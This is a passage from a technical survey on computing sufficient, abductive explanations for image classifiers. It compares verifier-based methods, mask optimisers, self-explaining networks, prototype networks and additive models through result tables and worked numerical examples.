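| VeriX+ | Fully connected, traffic signs | All within 0.01 | 313 | 56 s | Weights |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | Same | All within 0.01 | 333 | 9 s | Weights |
| VeriX+ | Small convolutional, traffic signs | All within 0.01 | 338 | 185 s | Weights |
| FAME, then VeriX+ | Same | All within 0.01 | 322 | 138 s | Weights |
| FAME | Small ResNet, CIFAR-10 | All within 2/255 | 783 (76%) | 32 min | Weights |
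| FaVeX, usual definition | 230,000 activations, MNIST | All within 0.25 | 452 (58%) | 4 h | Weights |
| FaVeX, changed definition | Same | All within 0.25 | 457 (58%) | 74 min | Weights |
| FaVeX, usual definition | 230,000 activations, CIFAR-10 | All within 16/255 | 731 | 7 h | Weights |
| FaVeX, changed definition | Same | All within 16/255 | 733 | 109 min | Weights |
| EXP-CAM | Three-layer convolutional, MNIST | Black | 8–16 (1–2%) | Seconds | Gradients and inner activations |
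| SEAMS | Four networks, ImageNet | Mostly blur | 1.0–1.7% | 40 s | Gradients |
| Extremal perturbations | Vision transformer, ImageNet | Blur | Areas set in advance | 40 s | Gradients |
| ReX | ResNet50, ImageNet | One fixed fill | 3.3% | 6 s | Predicted class |
| ReX | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | One fixed fill | 16.9% | 6 s | Predicted class |
| ReX | ConvNeXt-Large, ImageNet | One fixed fill | 2.9% | 6 s | Predicted class |

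The times were measured on machines ranging from an Apple M2 Pro to data-centre GPUs, so a twofold or threefold difference between papers means little. The gap between 6 seconds for a ResNet50 and four hours for a much smaller network is too large for hardware to explain.

The sizes can't be ranked in the same way, because the upper and lower rows cover different fills. Even the 452-pixel explanations don't guarantee that the class is preserved under black fill, since a white pixel can't turn black at ε = 0.25.

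Access to the network can determine which method to use before size or speed matters. If a company lets customers see only the class its image classifier predicts, they can run ReX but can't compute gradients or give the network to a verifier. With an open network, all the methods are possible in principle, although FaVeX handles only feedforward networks with ReLUs.

### Do abductive explanations suit image classifiers?

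Kelly and Chockler argue that abductive explanations can be computed effectively only for monotonic or linear models and "therefore are not suitable for image classifiers". In a monotonic model, the classes are ordered, and raising a feature's value never moves the prediction to a lower class. Later they write, more cautiously, that logic-based methods usually need assumptions such as monotonicity or linearity and scale poorly.

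VeriX+, FAME and FaVeX explained networks without requiring them to be monotonic or linear. Monotonicity or linearity makes each check easy because the worst fill is known in advance, as it is for the four-pixel classifier. For other networks, a verifier has to search for the worst fill, which is slower but still possible. The deletion algorithm relies only on the fact that keeping more pixels never breaks robust sufficiency, which is true of every classifier.

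The first layer of a ResNet50 alone has 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 activations, more than three times as many as De Palma and colleagues' entire largest network. An ImageNet picture has 50,176 pixels to test. If every test timed out at 60 seconds, computing one explanation would take almost five weeks, and the explanation would still include every pixel.

Kelly and Chockler, however, prove that their own kinds of explanation are also intractable to compute exactly, and use this to justify an approximation, so intractability is not a reason to prefer either approach. ReX and FAME may both return unnecessary pixels, but FAME's sets keep the guarantee for every fill within ε.

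A faster verifier might not be enough to make abductive explanations useful on ImageNet, because the explanations could be very large. Some evidence comes from an attack by Trędowicz and colleagues on 100 images. They changed at most 5% of the pixels, by at most 8/255 each, and chose the pixels with six explanation methods. On the transformer ViT-B/16, the attack changed the class for 85% to 99% of the images, depending on the method. On DeiT-III-B/16, a transformer with a different training recipe, it succeeded for 56% to 72%. Whenever such an attack succeeds, every AXp at that radius must include at least one of the attacked pixels. If changes to many other small regions can also change the class, an AXp must include a pixel from each region and may cover most of the photograph. The methods had ranked the attacked pixels as important, so an AXp might still leave much of the rest free.

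Separately, Chockler and colleagues set aside sufficiency under any fill because it gives less intuitive results on images. They cite explanations produced by Anchors, but these are weak evidence about abductive explanations because Anchors only tests samples. The 452-pixel explanations support the objection better, since De Palma and colleagues themselves consider an explanation of that size too large to be meaningful. In one MNIST image, however, the smaller group of pixels with counterexamples suggests how the digit could turn into another.

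The results support a narrower version of Kelly and Chockler's view. Computing abductive explanations is infeasible for standard ImageNet networks. On networks with hundreds of thousands of activations, the explanations are large and slow to compute. On small networks, computing them takes seconds or minutes.

### What a fair comparison would need

The comparison in *EXP-CAM* could be repeated properly with existing tools. The MNIST convolutional network used by Boumazouza and colleagues is a good candidate, because VeriX+ handles it in about a minute and a mask optimiser would need only seconds. Both families of methods would explain the same images, and the results would list images with empty AXps separately, since including or dropping them can change the average greatly. Every mask would be made binary before its pixels were counted. On colour images, the three colour values at each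 position would count as one pixel.

Both tests would then apply to each set, whichever method produced it. The network would run on the set with black, blurred, grey and random fills, and a verifier would look for the largest radius at which the set is still sufficient. A binary search with ten verifier calls can find this radius to within a thousandth of the brightness range. If the verifier runs out of time, the result is an interval between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample.

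For the four-pixel image, the limit is 5.5 divided by the total weight of the hidden pixels, up to the full range of 1:

| Kept pixels | Size | Class under black fill | Sufficient for ε up to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | A | 0.69 |
| d | 1 | not-A | 0.79 |
| a, b | 2 | A | 0.92 |
| a, d | 2 | A | 1 (full range) |

The sets {a} and {d} are tied for smallest. In the tests, {a} works under black fill and {d} doesn't, but {d} withstands somewhat larger changes around the original image. The sets {a, b} and {a, d} are also the same size, but only {a, d} is sufficient over the full range. A similar table for real digits would show what the extra pixels in an AXp add.

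The backward search by Carter and colleagues, which hides pixels one at a time, could also be run on the same network with black fill to help separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the search. If it also found sets of about 12 pixels, the masks would be small mainly because of black fill, not gradient descent. If it needed 60, gradient descent would have found smaller sets that a simpler search missed.

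The order in which features are tested can triple the size of an abductive explanation, and the loss weights can change the size of a mask just as much. A comparison should therefore run each method with several settings, chosen on images outside the comparison, and include the time spent choosing them. Suhail and colleagues report that a mask takes seconds, but finding suitable loss weights for an image may take many runs.

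Running a verifier for this comparison isn't yet feasible on ImageNet networks, but an attack can partly replace it. Trędowicz and colleagues changed only the pixels that each method had selected. An attack that tests sufficiency would instead hold those pixels fixed and search for values of all the others that change the network's prediction. Finding such values within the stated region would disprove robust sufficiency there, but a failed attack would leave the question open.

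## Methods that combine learning with a check

Mask optimisers find small sets of pixels quickly but without any guarantees. Verifiers provide proofs but spend most of their time searching for a set. One way to combine the two is to learn a mask and then check it. Other methods change the classifier so that it outputs a set of pixels along with the class or becomes easier to verify.

### Checking a finished mask with a verifier

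One verifier call can decide whether a binary mask is a weak abductive explanation. The deletion algorithm repeats this query for every pixel, as Bassan and colleagues describe in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. If a 12-pixel mask passes, deletion can start from those 12 pixels instead of all 784 and find an AXp in 12 more calls.

These verifier calls are difficult because nearly every pixel is free to vary from the start, and the verifier may time out without an answer. A pass also means very little when no change within ε affects the class, because every mask, including the empty one, then passes at that radius. It therefore makes sense to test the empty mask first.

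If the mask fails, the counterexample helps to repair it. In the four-pixel image, a black-fill mask would keep {a}. Over the full range, the verifier could return an image in which b and c are black and d is white, with a score of −2.5. Changing b, c and d together can therefore change the class, so every AXp contains at least one of them. Restoring these pixels one at a time shows which changes are needed. With b white again, the score is −0.5 and the class is still not-A, but restoring c or d as well brings back class A. Changing c and d is therefore enough to change the class, so the mask must include at least one of them. Adding d gives {a, d}, which is an AXp. Adding c gives {a, c}, which fails again, and the next counterexample shows that the mask needs another pixel.

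Repairing a mask can add too many pixels. If the mask is {a} and the repair adds c and then d, the result is {a, c, d}. A deletion pass that tests pixel a first removes it and returns {c, d}, which contains nothing from the original mask. To stay close to that mask, deletion should test the added pixels first.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, ran all three steps on tabular data. They checked explanations of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The explanations came from Anchors and from LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. They call an explanation optimistic if the solver finds a counterexample. On two of the five datasets, more than 99% of the explanations from Anchors were optimistic, and on two others more than 80% were.

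In one example from Ignatiev and colleagues, a classifier labels a pit viper a reptile. Anchors explained this with four features: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset has all four, but the classifier labels it an amphibian. The explanation that Ignatiev and colleagues computed has six features: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Their failure rates also count combinations of features that, unlike the toad's, belong to no real animal.

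For images, the VeriX+ phase that Boumazouza and colleagues run after FAME resembles the shrinking step. But a learned mask would have to pass the check first, because it doesn't come with a proof as FAME's set does.

### Sampling fills when no verifier can cope

No verifier can handle a standard ImageNet network, but anyone with access to the network can run it on a few hundred random fills. Suppose 299 independent fills all preserve the class. We can then say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of fills from that distribution do. If more than 1% of fills changed the class, the chance of drawing 299 in a row that don't would be below 0.99^299, which is just under 5%. In general, to support the claim that at most a share q of fills change the class, with an error probability of δ, the number of draws has to be at least

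log(δ) / log(1 − q)

Raising the claim from 99% to 99.9% of fills takes 2,995 draws. In the four-pixel image, keeping a and b and filling the other pixels uniformly at random changes the class in about 1.6% of draws, so that set would pass a 299-draw check less than 1% of the time. A set for which only one fill in 10,000 changes the class would usually pass.

The user has to choose the mask before drawing the fills. Suppose someone tests 20 masks, each of which fails on slightly more than 1% of fills, and reports whichever one passes. Each has nearly a 5% chance of passing, so if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Dividing the permitted error by 20 corrects for this and raises the number of draws to 597 per mask. Fills used in training don't count towards the test, because the optimiser has already fitted the mask to them.

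Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, use the same formula to study whether a label stays the same when more of the image is revealed. They keep the fill fixed at zero and randomly reveal up to r more features of the original image. In one photograph, the features selected by LIME preserve the label "loggerhead sea turtle", but revealing three more changes it to "coral reef". If some draws change the class, a second formula gives the number of draws needed to estimate how often this happens. Estimating it to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes 18,445 draws.

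Even after a run without failures, the theorem of Jin and colleagues allows a share q of the added sets to change the class. They say such a run certifies "hard stability", but they define that as no added set changing the class, which the theorem does not prove. Suppose 100 features are hidden, r is 3, and the class changes only when two particular features are both revealed. Only 99 of the 166,751 possible sets contain both, so 299 draws would miss all of them about 84% of the time.

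*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) changes the classifier so that it can prove a prediction stays the same when features are added to the explanation. The new classifier averages the original's outputs over many random maskings, each of which keeps a feature with probability λ. Revealing one more feature can then change any class's output by at most λ. The leading class can lose λ while a rival gains λ, so its lead must exceed 2λ for each added feature. Because outputs lie between 0 and 1, λ can be at most one half for the proof to cover even one added feature. At that setting, the classifier works from images with about half their features missing. The proof applies only to the averaged classifier, and Jin and colleagues point out that heavy averaging reduces accuracy.

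### A network that outputs its own subset

Checking comes after the search in all of these methods. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, build a test into training instead. Their method, sufficient subset training (SST), trains a network with two outputs, the class scores and a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The pixels with a number of at least 0.5 form the subset S. The image then goes through the network a second time, with S kept and the other pixels filled. Training minimises

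prediction loss + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · cardinality loss

The prediction loss is the usual penalty for a wrong class. The faithfulness loss is the negative log of the network's second-pass confidence in the class it predicted on the first pass. The cardinality loss is the sum of the pixel numbers, which favours small subsets. In the image experiments, λ is 1 and only ξ needs tuning.

The second pass uses a fixed fill (baseline masking), random fills (probabilistic masking) or an attack (robust masking), depending on the kind of sufficiency wanted. The attack changes only the hidden pixels, starting from random values within ε and taking repeated gradient steps towards a change of class.

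The next table compares SST under robust masking with three methods that explain ordinary networks. "Survived" is the share of subsets for which an attack with ε = 0.12 did not change the class.

| Method | MNIST: kept | MNIST: survived | ImageNet: kept | ImageNet: survived | ImageNet: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1.42% | 99.28% | 0.46% | 80.88% | about 0.0001 s |
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 20.29% | 88.94% | 119 s |
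| Sufficient input subsets | 2.35% | 98.08% | 0.15% | 77.32% | 262 s |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 40.36% | 97.56% | 78.97% | 90.92% | 267 s |

SST is by far the fastest, because it outputs the subset along with the prediction. On ImageNet, though, almost one in five of its subsets failed under the attack. Accuracy rose by 0.15 percentage points on MNIST but fell by 1.96 on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on ImageNet. Training takes about twice as much computation as usual, and more when it includes the attack. SST also can't explain an existing network, because it produces a new one.

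The MNIST subsets contain about 11 pixels, and the hidden pixels stay within 0.12 of their original values. The rest of the digit is therefore still clearly visible, so the result doesn't show that 11 pixels are enough to recognise it. The table has no row for the empty set, which might also have survived many of the attacks. Sufficient input subsets of about 18 pixels survived 98% of the time, although neither the search nor the network's training was designed to resist attacks. This suggests the attack was fairly easy to withstand with or without those pixels.

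The other fills gave very different sizes on MNIST. Probabilistic masking with uniform noise kept 0.65% of the pixels, while baseline masking with black kept 23.69%, even though a single fill is the easiest test to pass. Bassan and colleagues suggest that always using the same fill biases the network towards unusual images. Each of the three sizes also comes from a different network, trained on its own fill, so they don't measure how many pixels each kind of sufficiency requires for one network. The existing methods did badly under black fill. Fong and Vedaldi's masks kept 40% of the image but preserved the class only 16.72% of the time.

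Training against an attack doesn't amount to a proof, because gradient steps can lead away from a counterexample. Take a network with one hidden pixel p between 0 and 1 and the margin

0.1 + p − 2.6 · ReLU(p − 0.5)

An attack that starts at p = 0.4 lowers the margin by reducing p and ends at p = 0, where the margin is 0.1 and the class doesn't change. But at p = 1 the margin is −0.2 and the class changes. A few more starting points would find this counterexample, but with hundreds of hidden pixels, no practical number of starts covers the region. The share of subsets that survive an attack is therefore an upper limit on the share that are robustly sufficient. Since SST outputs an ordinary binary mask, a verifier could check it on a network as small as the one for MNIST.

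### A classifier that receives only the masked image

SST still predicts the class from the whole image and uses the masked image only for training. A classifier that receives only the masked image can't base its answer directly on anything the mask removed. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) build such a system in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* by training two networks together. A mask generator receives the image and outputs a mask. The hidden parts of the image are replaced with noise that has the original's average brightness and contrast, and a ResNet-18 classifies the result. The same ResNet-18 also classifies the unmasked image separately for comparison.

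Training uses five equally weighted losses. Two penalise wrong classes, one for each version of the image, and a third keeps the classifier's internal representations of the two versions similar. The fourth favours smooth masks, and the fifth compares the distribution of mask values with a target in which most values are near 0 or 1. A plain penalty on the sum of the mask would not enforce this, because dimming the whole image evenly could satisfy that penalty.

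On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 70.22%, while the new classifier reached 69.76% on unmasked images and 68.02% on masked ones. The loss was larger on the small pictures of CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 75.47% to 67.04% with masks. When Formby and colleagues put ImageNet objects on new backgrounds, masking raised accuracy from the ordinary network's 57.23% to 59.97%, so the masks seem to remove some misleading background. But the masks aren't small, with an average value of about 50% in a test on 500 ImageNet images.

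A mask for an existing network, such as {p} in the earlier three-pixel example, can be sufficient without having played any part in the original prediction. This design solves that problem because the classifier computes the masked prediction from the masked image. Formby and colleagues conclude that the method gives a direct guarantee about the information available to the classifier.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the mask generator has processed the whole image. Suppose pixel p is white in every image. The generator keeps p when another pixel, q, is white and hides p when q is black. The classifier outputs A whenever p is visible. Every explanation for A then consists of p alone, although q always determines the class. The generator has passed the answer to the classifier through the mask, as it did with the strokes of the 7 on the blank white image.

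Changing a hidden pixel can therefore change the mask, and through it the class. Even if the kept pixels are robustly sufficient for the classifier with the mask held fixed, they are not for the system as a whole, so a proof would have to cover both networks. The smoothness loss rules out some elaborate codes, but the shape or position of a smooth mask can still depend on the class. SST has a similar weakness because the same network selects the pixels and learns to classify the result. With probabilistic masking, it needed only about five pixels to preserve its choice among ten digits amid random noise, which may be a sign that the mask encodes the class.

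One test would be to apply the mask for a bird to a photograph of a dog. If the classifier outputs "bird", the shape of the mask encodes the class. That could be partly harmless, because a mask that follows a bird closely has a bird's outline. It would be more worrying if the masks' shapes were unrelated to the object but still determined the class.

Soft mask values also leak information. At a value of 0.2, a fifth of the original pixel value remains, mixed with noise. Binary masks would make it much clearer what reached the classifier, and the user could count the pixels.

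### Proofs over prototypes instead of pixels

Several hundred scattered pixels are hard to interpret even when they come with a proof. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* instead proves explanations in terms of features inside a network. It uses networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are stored features from parts of training images. An encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and the network records each prototype's highest similarity to any vector in the grid. The class scores are weighted sums of these similarities.

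The paper's example has two classes of penguin and five prototypes:

| | Emperor beak | Neck patch | Black back | Royal beak | Yellow crests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in the image | 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 | |
| Weight for emperor penguin | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| Weight for royal penguin | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 115 |

Such networks usually explain a prediction by showing the most similar prototypes. If they show only one, the explanation in this example is the royal beak. But an image with similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 has the same explanation, and it scores higher for emperor (137) than for royal (115).

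Showing the top two prototypes is enough in this case. If the two highest similarities are 8 for the royal beak and 3 for the neck patch, the other three must lie between 0 and 3. The worst case for the royal penguin is then 3 for the emperor beak, 3 for the black back and 0 for the crests. That gives 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the class must be royal. The neck patch is evidence for the emperor penguin, but the explanation needs it because its similarity limits the other three.

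This check uses only arithmetic, so it needs no verifier. The paper also gives a finer version, which fixes the distances between individual feature vectors and some prototypes and bounds the distances to the remaining prototypes with the triangle inequality.

The guarantee covers every possible image that meets the condition on the features and is not limited to a radius ε. However, it does not identify which pixels to hold fixed, because each feature vector can depend on a large part of the image. It also requires a network with this structure. The bounds may include combinations of features that no image produces, so an explanation may be longer than necessary.

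The explanations are often too long to read. On photographs of 200 bird species, the simple version needed 239 prototypes on average, while a user might expect to see about ten. The finer version needed about 671 pairs of feature vectors and prototypes for correctly classified birds and all 98,000 pairs for misclassified ones. On CIFAR-10, explanations averaged only 8.7 pairs. The paper concludes that these networks are less interpretable than earlier work claimed, because a short list of prototypes rarely guarantees the class.

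### Networks that add up separate features

The smallest abductive explanation is out of reach for general networks, but not for all of them. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study networks that process each feature separately and add the results:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

Each f_i is a small neural network with one input. The four-pixel classifier is the simplest case, where every f_i is a straight line. No feature affects another's contribution, so the worst fill for several features combines the worst value of each.

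The algorithm first works out how far each feature alone could lower the score. Verifier calls on the small networks narrow these amounts until their order is certain. The algorithm then frees as many features as it can, starting with the one that could lower the score least. In the four-pixel image it returns {a, d}, the same set that FAME's certificate left. The result is always a smallest explanation, because exchanging a freed feature for a kept one could only lower the worst-case score or leave it unchanged. Once the order is known, a binary search needs about log₂ n calls on the full network.

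On a credit dataset, the new method's explanations had 3.76 features on average. Ordinary deletion kept 12.42 with an arbitrary order and 3.82 with a sensitivity order, so the sensitivity order alone achieved most of the reduction. On breast cancer data, the new method kept 4 features and took 36 seconds, while deletion kept more than 16 with either order and took more than 600 seconds. The new method was slower than deletion on a third dataset.

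Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier call with a check at 1,000 evenly spaced values. The explanations became smaller and took only a few seconds to compute, but a verifier confirmed 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the third dataset. Sampling can miss dips between the points, even on a curve with a single input.

Purely additive networks are severely limited on images because they score every pixel separately, while recognising a stroke or an edge requires looking at several pixels at once. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) allow terms that depend on small groups of features. They prove that finding a smallest explanation then becomes as hard as for general networks, even if the group size is capped at a constant.

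One way to recover efficient algorithms is to strengthen the definition of sufficiency so that a hidden feature may take a different value in each term. Suppose two terms share a hidden feature that is 0 or 1. If it is 0, they contribute −2 and 3, and if it is 1, they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the predicted class does not change. The stronger definition also lets the feature be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second, which gives −4, so it rejects the set of visible features. Every set it accepts is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it may reject the smallest sufficient set. Explanations found this way were smaller than those from both deletion orders on only four of nine tabular datasets.

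The other way is to require that the groups don't link up into large clusters. The algorithm then finds a true smallest explanation, and its explanations were the smallest on all nine datasets. On a home-loan dataset, they contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for deletion. This condition rarely suits image networks. If one term uses pixels 1 and 2, the next uses 2 and 3, and so on along the row, all the pixels form a single cluster. Separate blocks of 2 × 2 pixels would satisfy the condition, but the network could then only add up evidence from each block, not respond to how the contents of different blocks fit together.

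### Explanations that need only a sample

Sample-based explanations put no restriction on the network. As in the work of Amgoud and colleagues, a set of features is sufficient if every input in a given sample that shares those feature values with the input being explained also has its class. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, by Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, gives faster algorithms for this definition. They compare the input with each member of the sample that has a different class and list the features that differ. As with CXps, an explanation must include at least one feature from each list.

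In their example, the input (1, 1, 1, 1) has class 1. The sample contains four inputs with class 0:

| Input with class 0 | Features that differ |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 4 |

Feature 1 is on every list, so {1} is an explanation, and {2, 4} is another. If the sample grows to include (1, 0, 1, 1) with class 0, feature 1 is no longer enough. Marques-Silva and colleagues call these explanations optimistic for this reason. A larger sample can show that an explanation needs more features, but it never makes an existing feature removable.

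Finding one explanation takes time proportional to the size of the table. Tests on 30 datasets, some with more than a million rows, took at most 71 seconds once the program had the shortest lists. Computing all of those lists took up to 8.7 hours. Finding a smallest explanation is NP-hard, but in these tests it took no longer than finding an ordinary one.

The guarantee is exact for the sample but does not cover other inputs. Marques-Silva and colleagues leave non-tabular data to future work, and a collection of photographs would make a poor sample because exact pixel values rarely recur. But they also allow samples made by querying the model, so the method could be applied to an image by dividing it into 49 regions, hiding random combinations of them under a fixed fill, and recording the class each time. Each region is then a feature with two values, original or hidden, and the algorithm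 returns a set of regions that no recorded combination contradicts. Testing that set on 299 new combinations, with its regions kept and the others hidden at random, would extend the claim from the recorded sample to the distribution it was drawn from.
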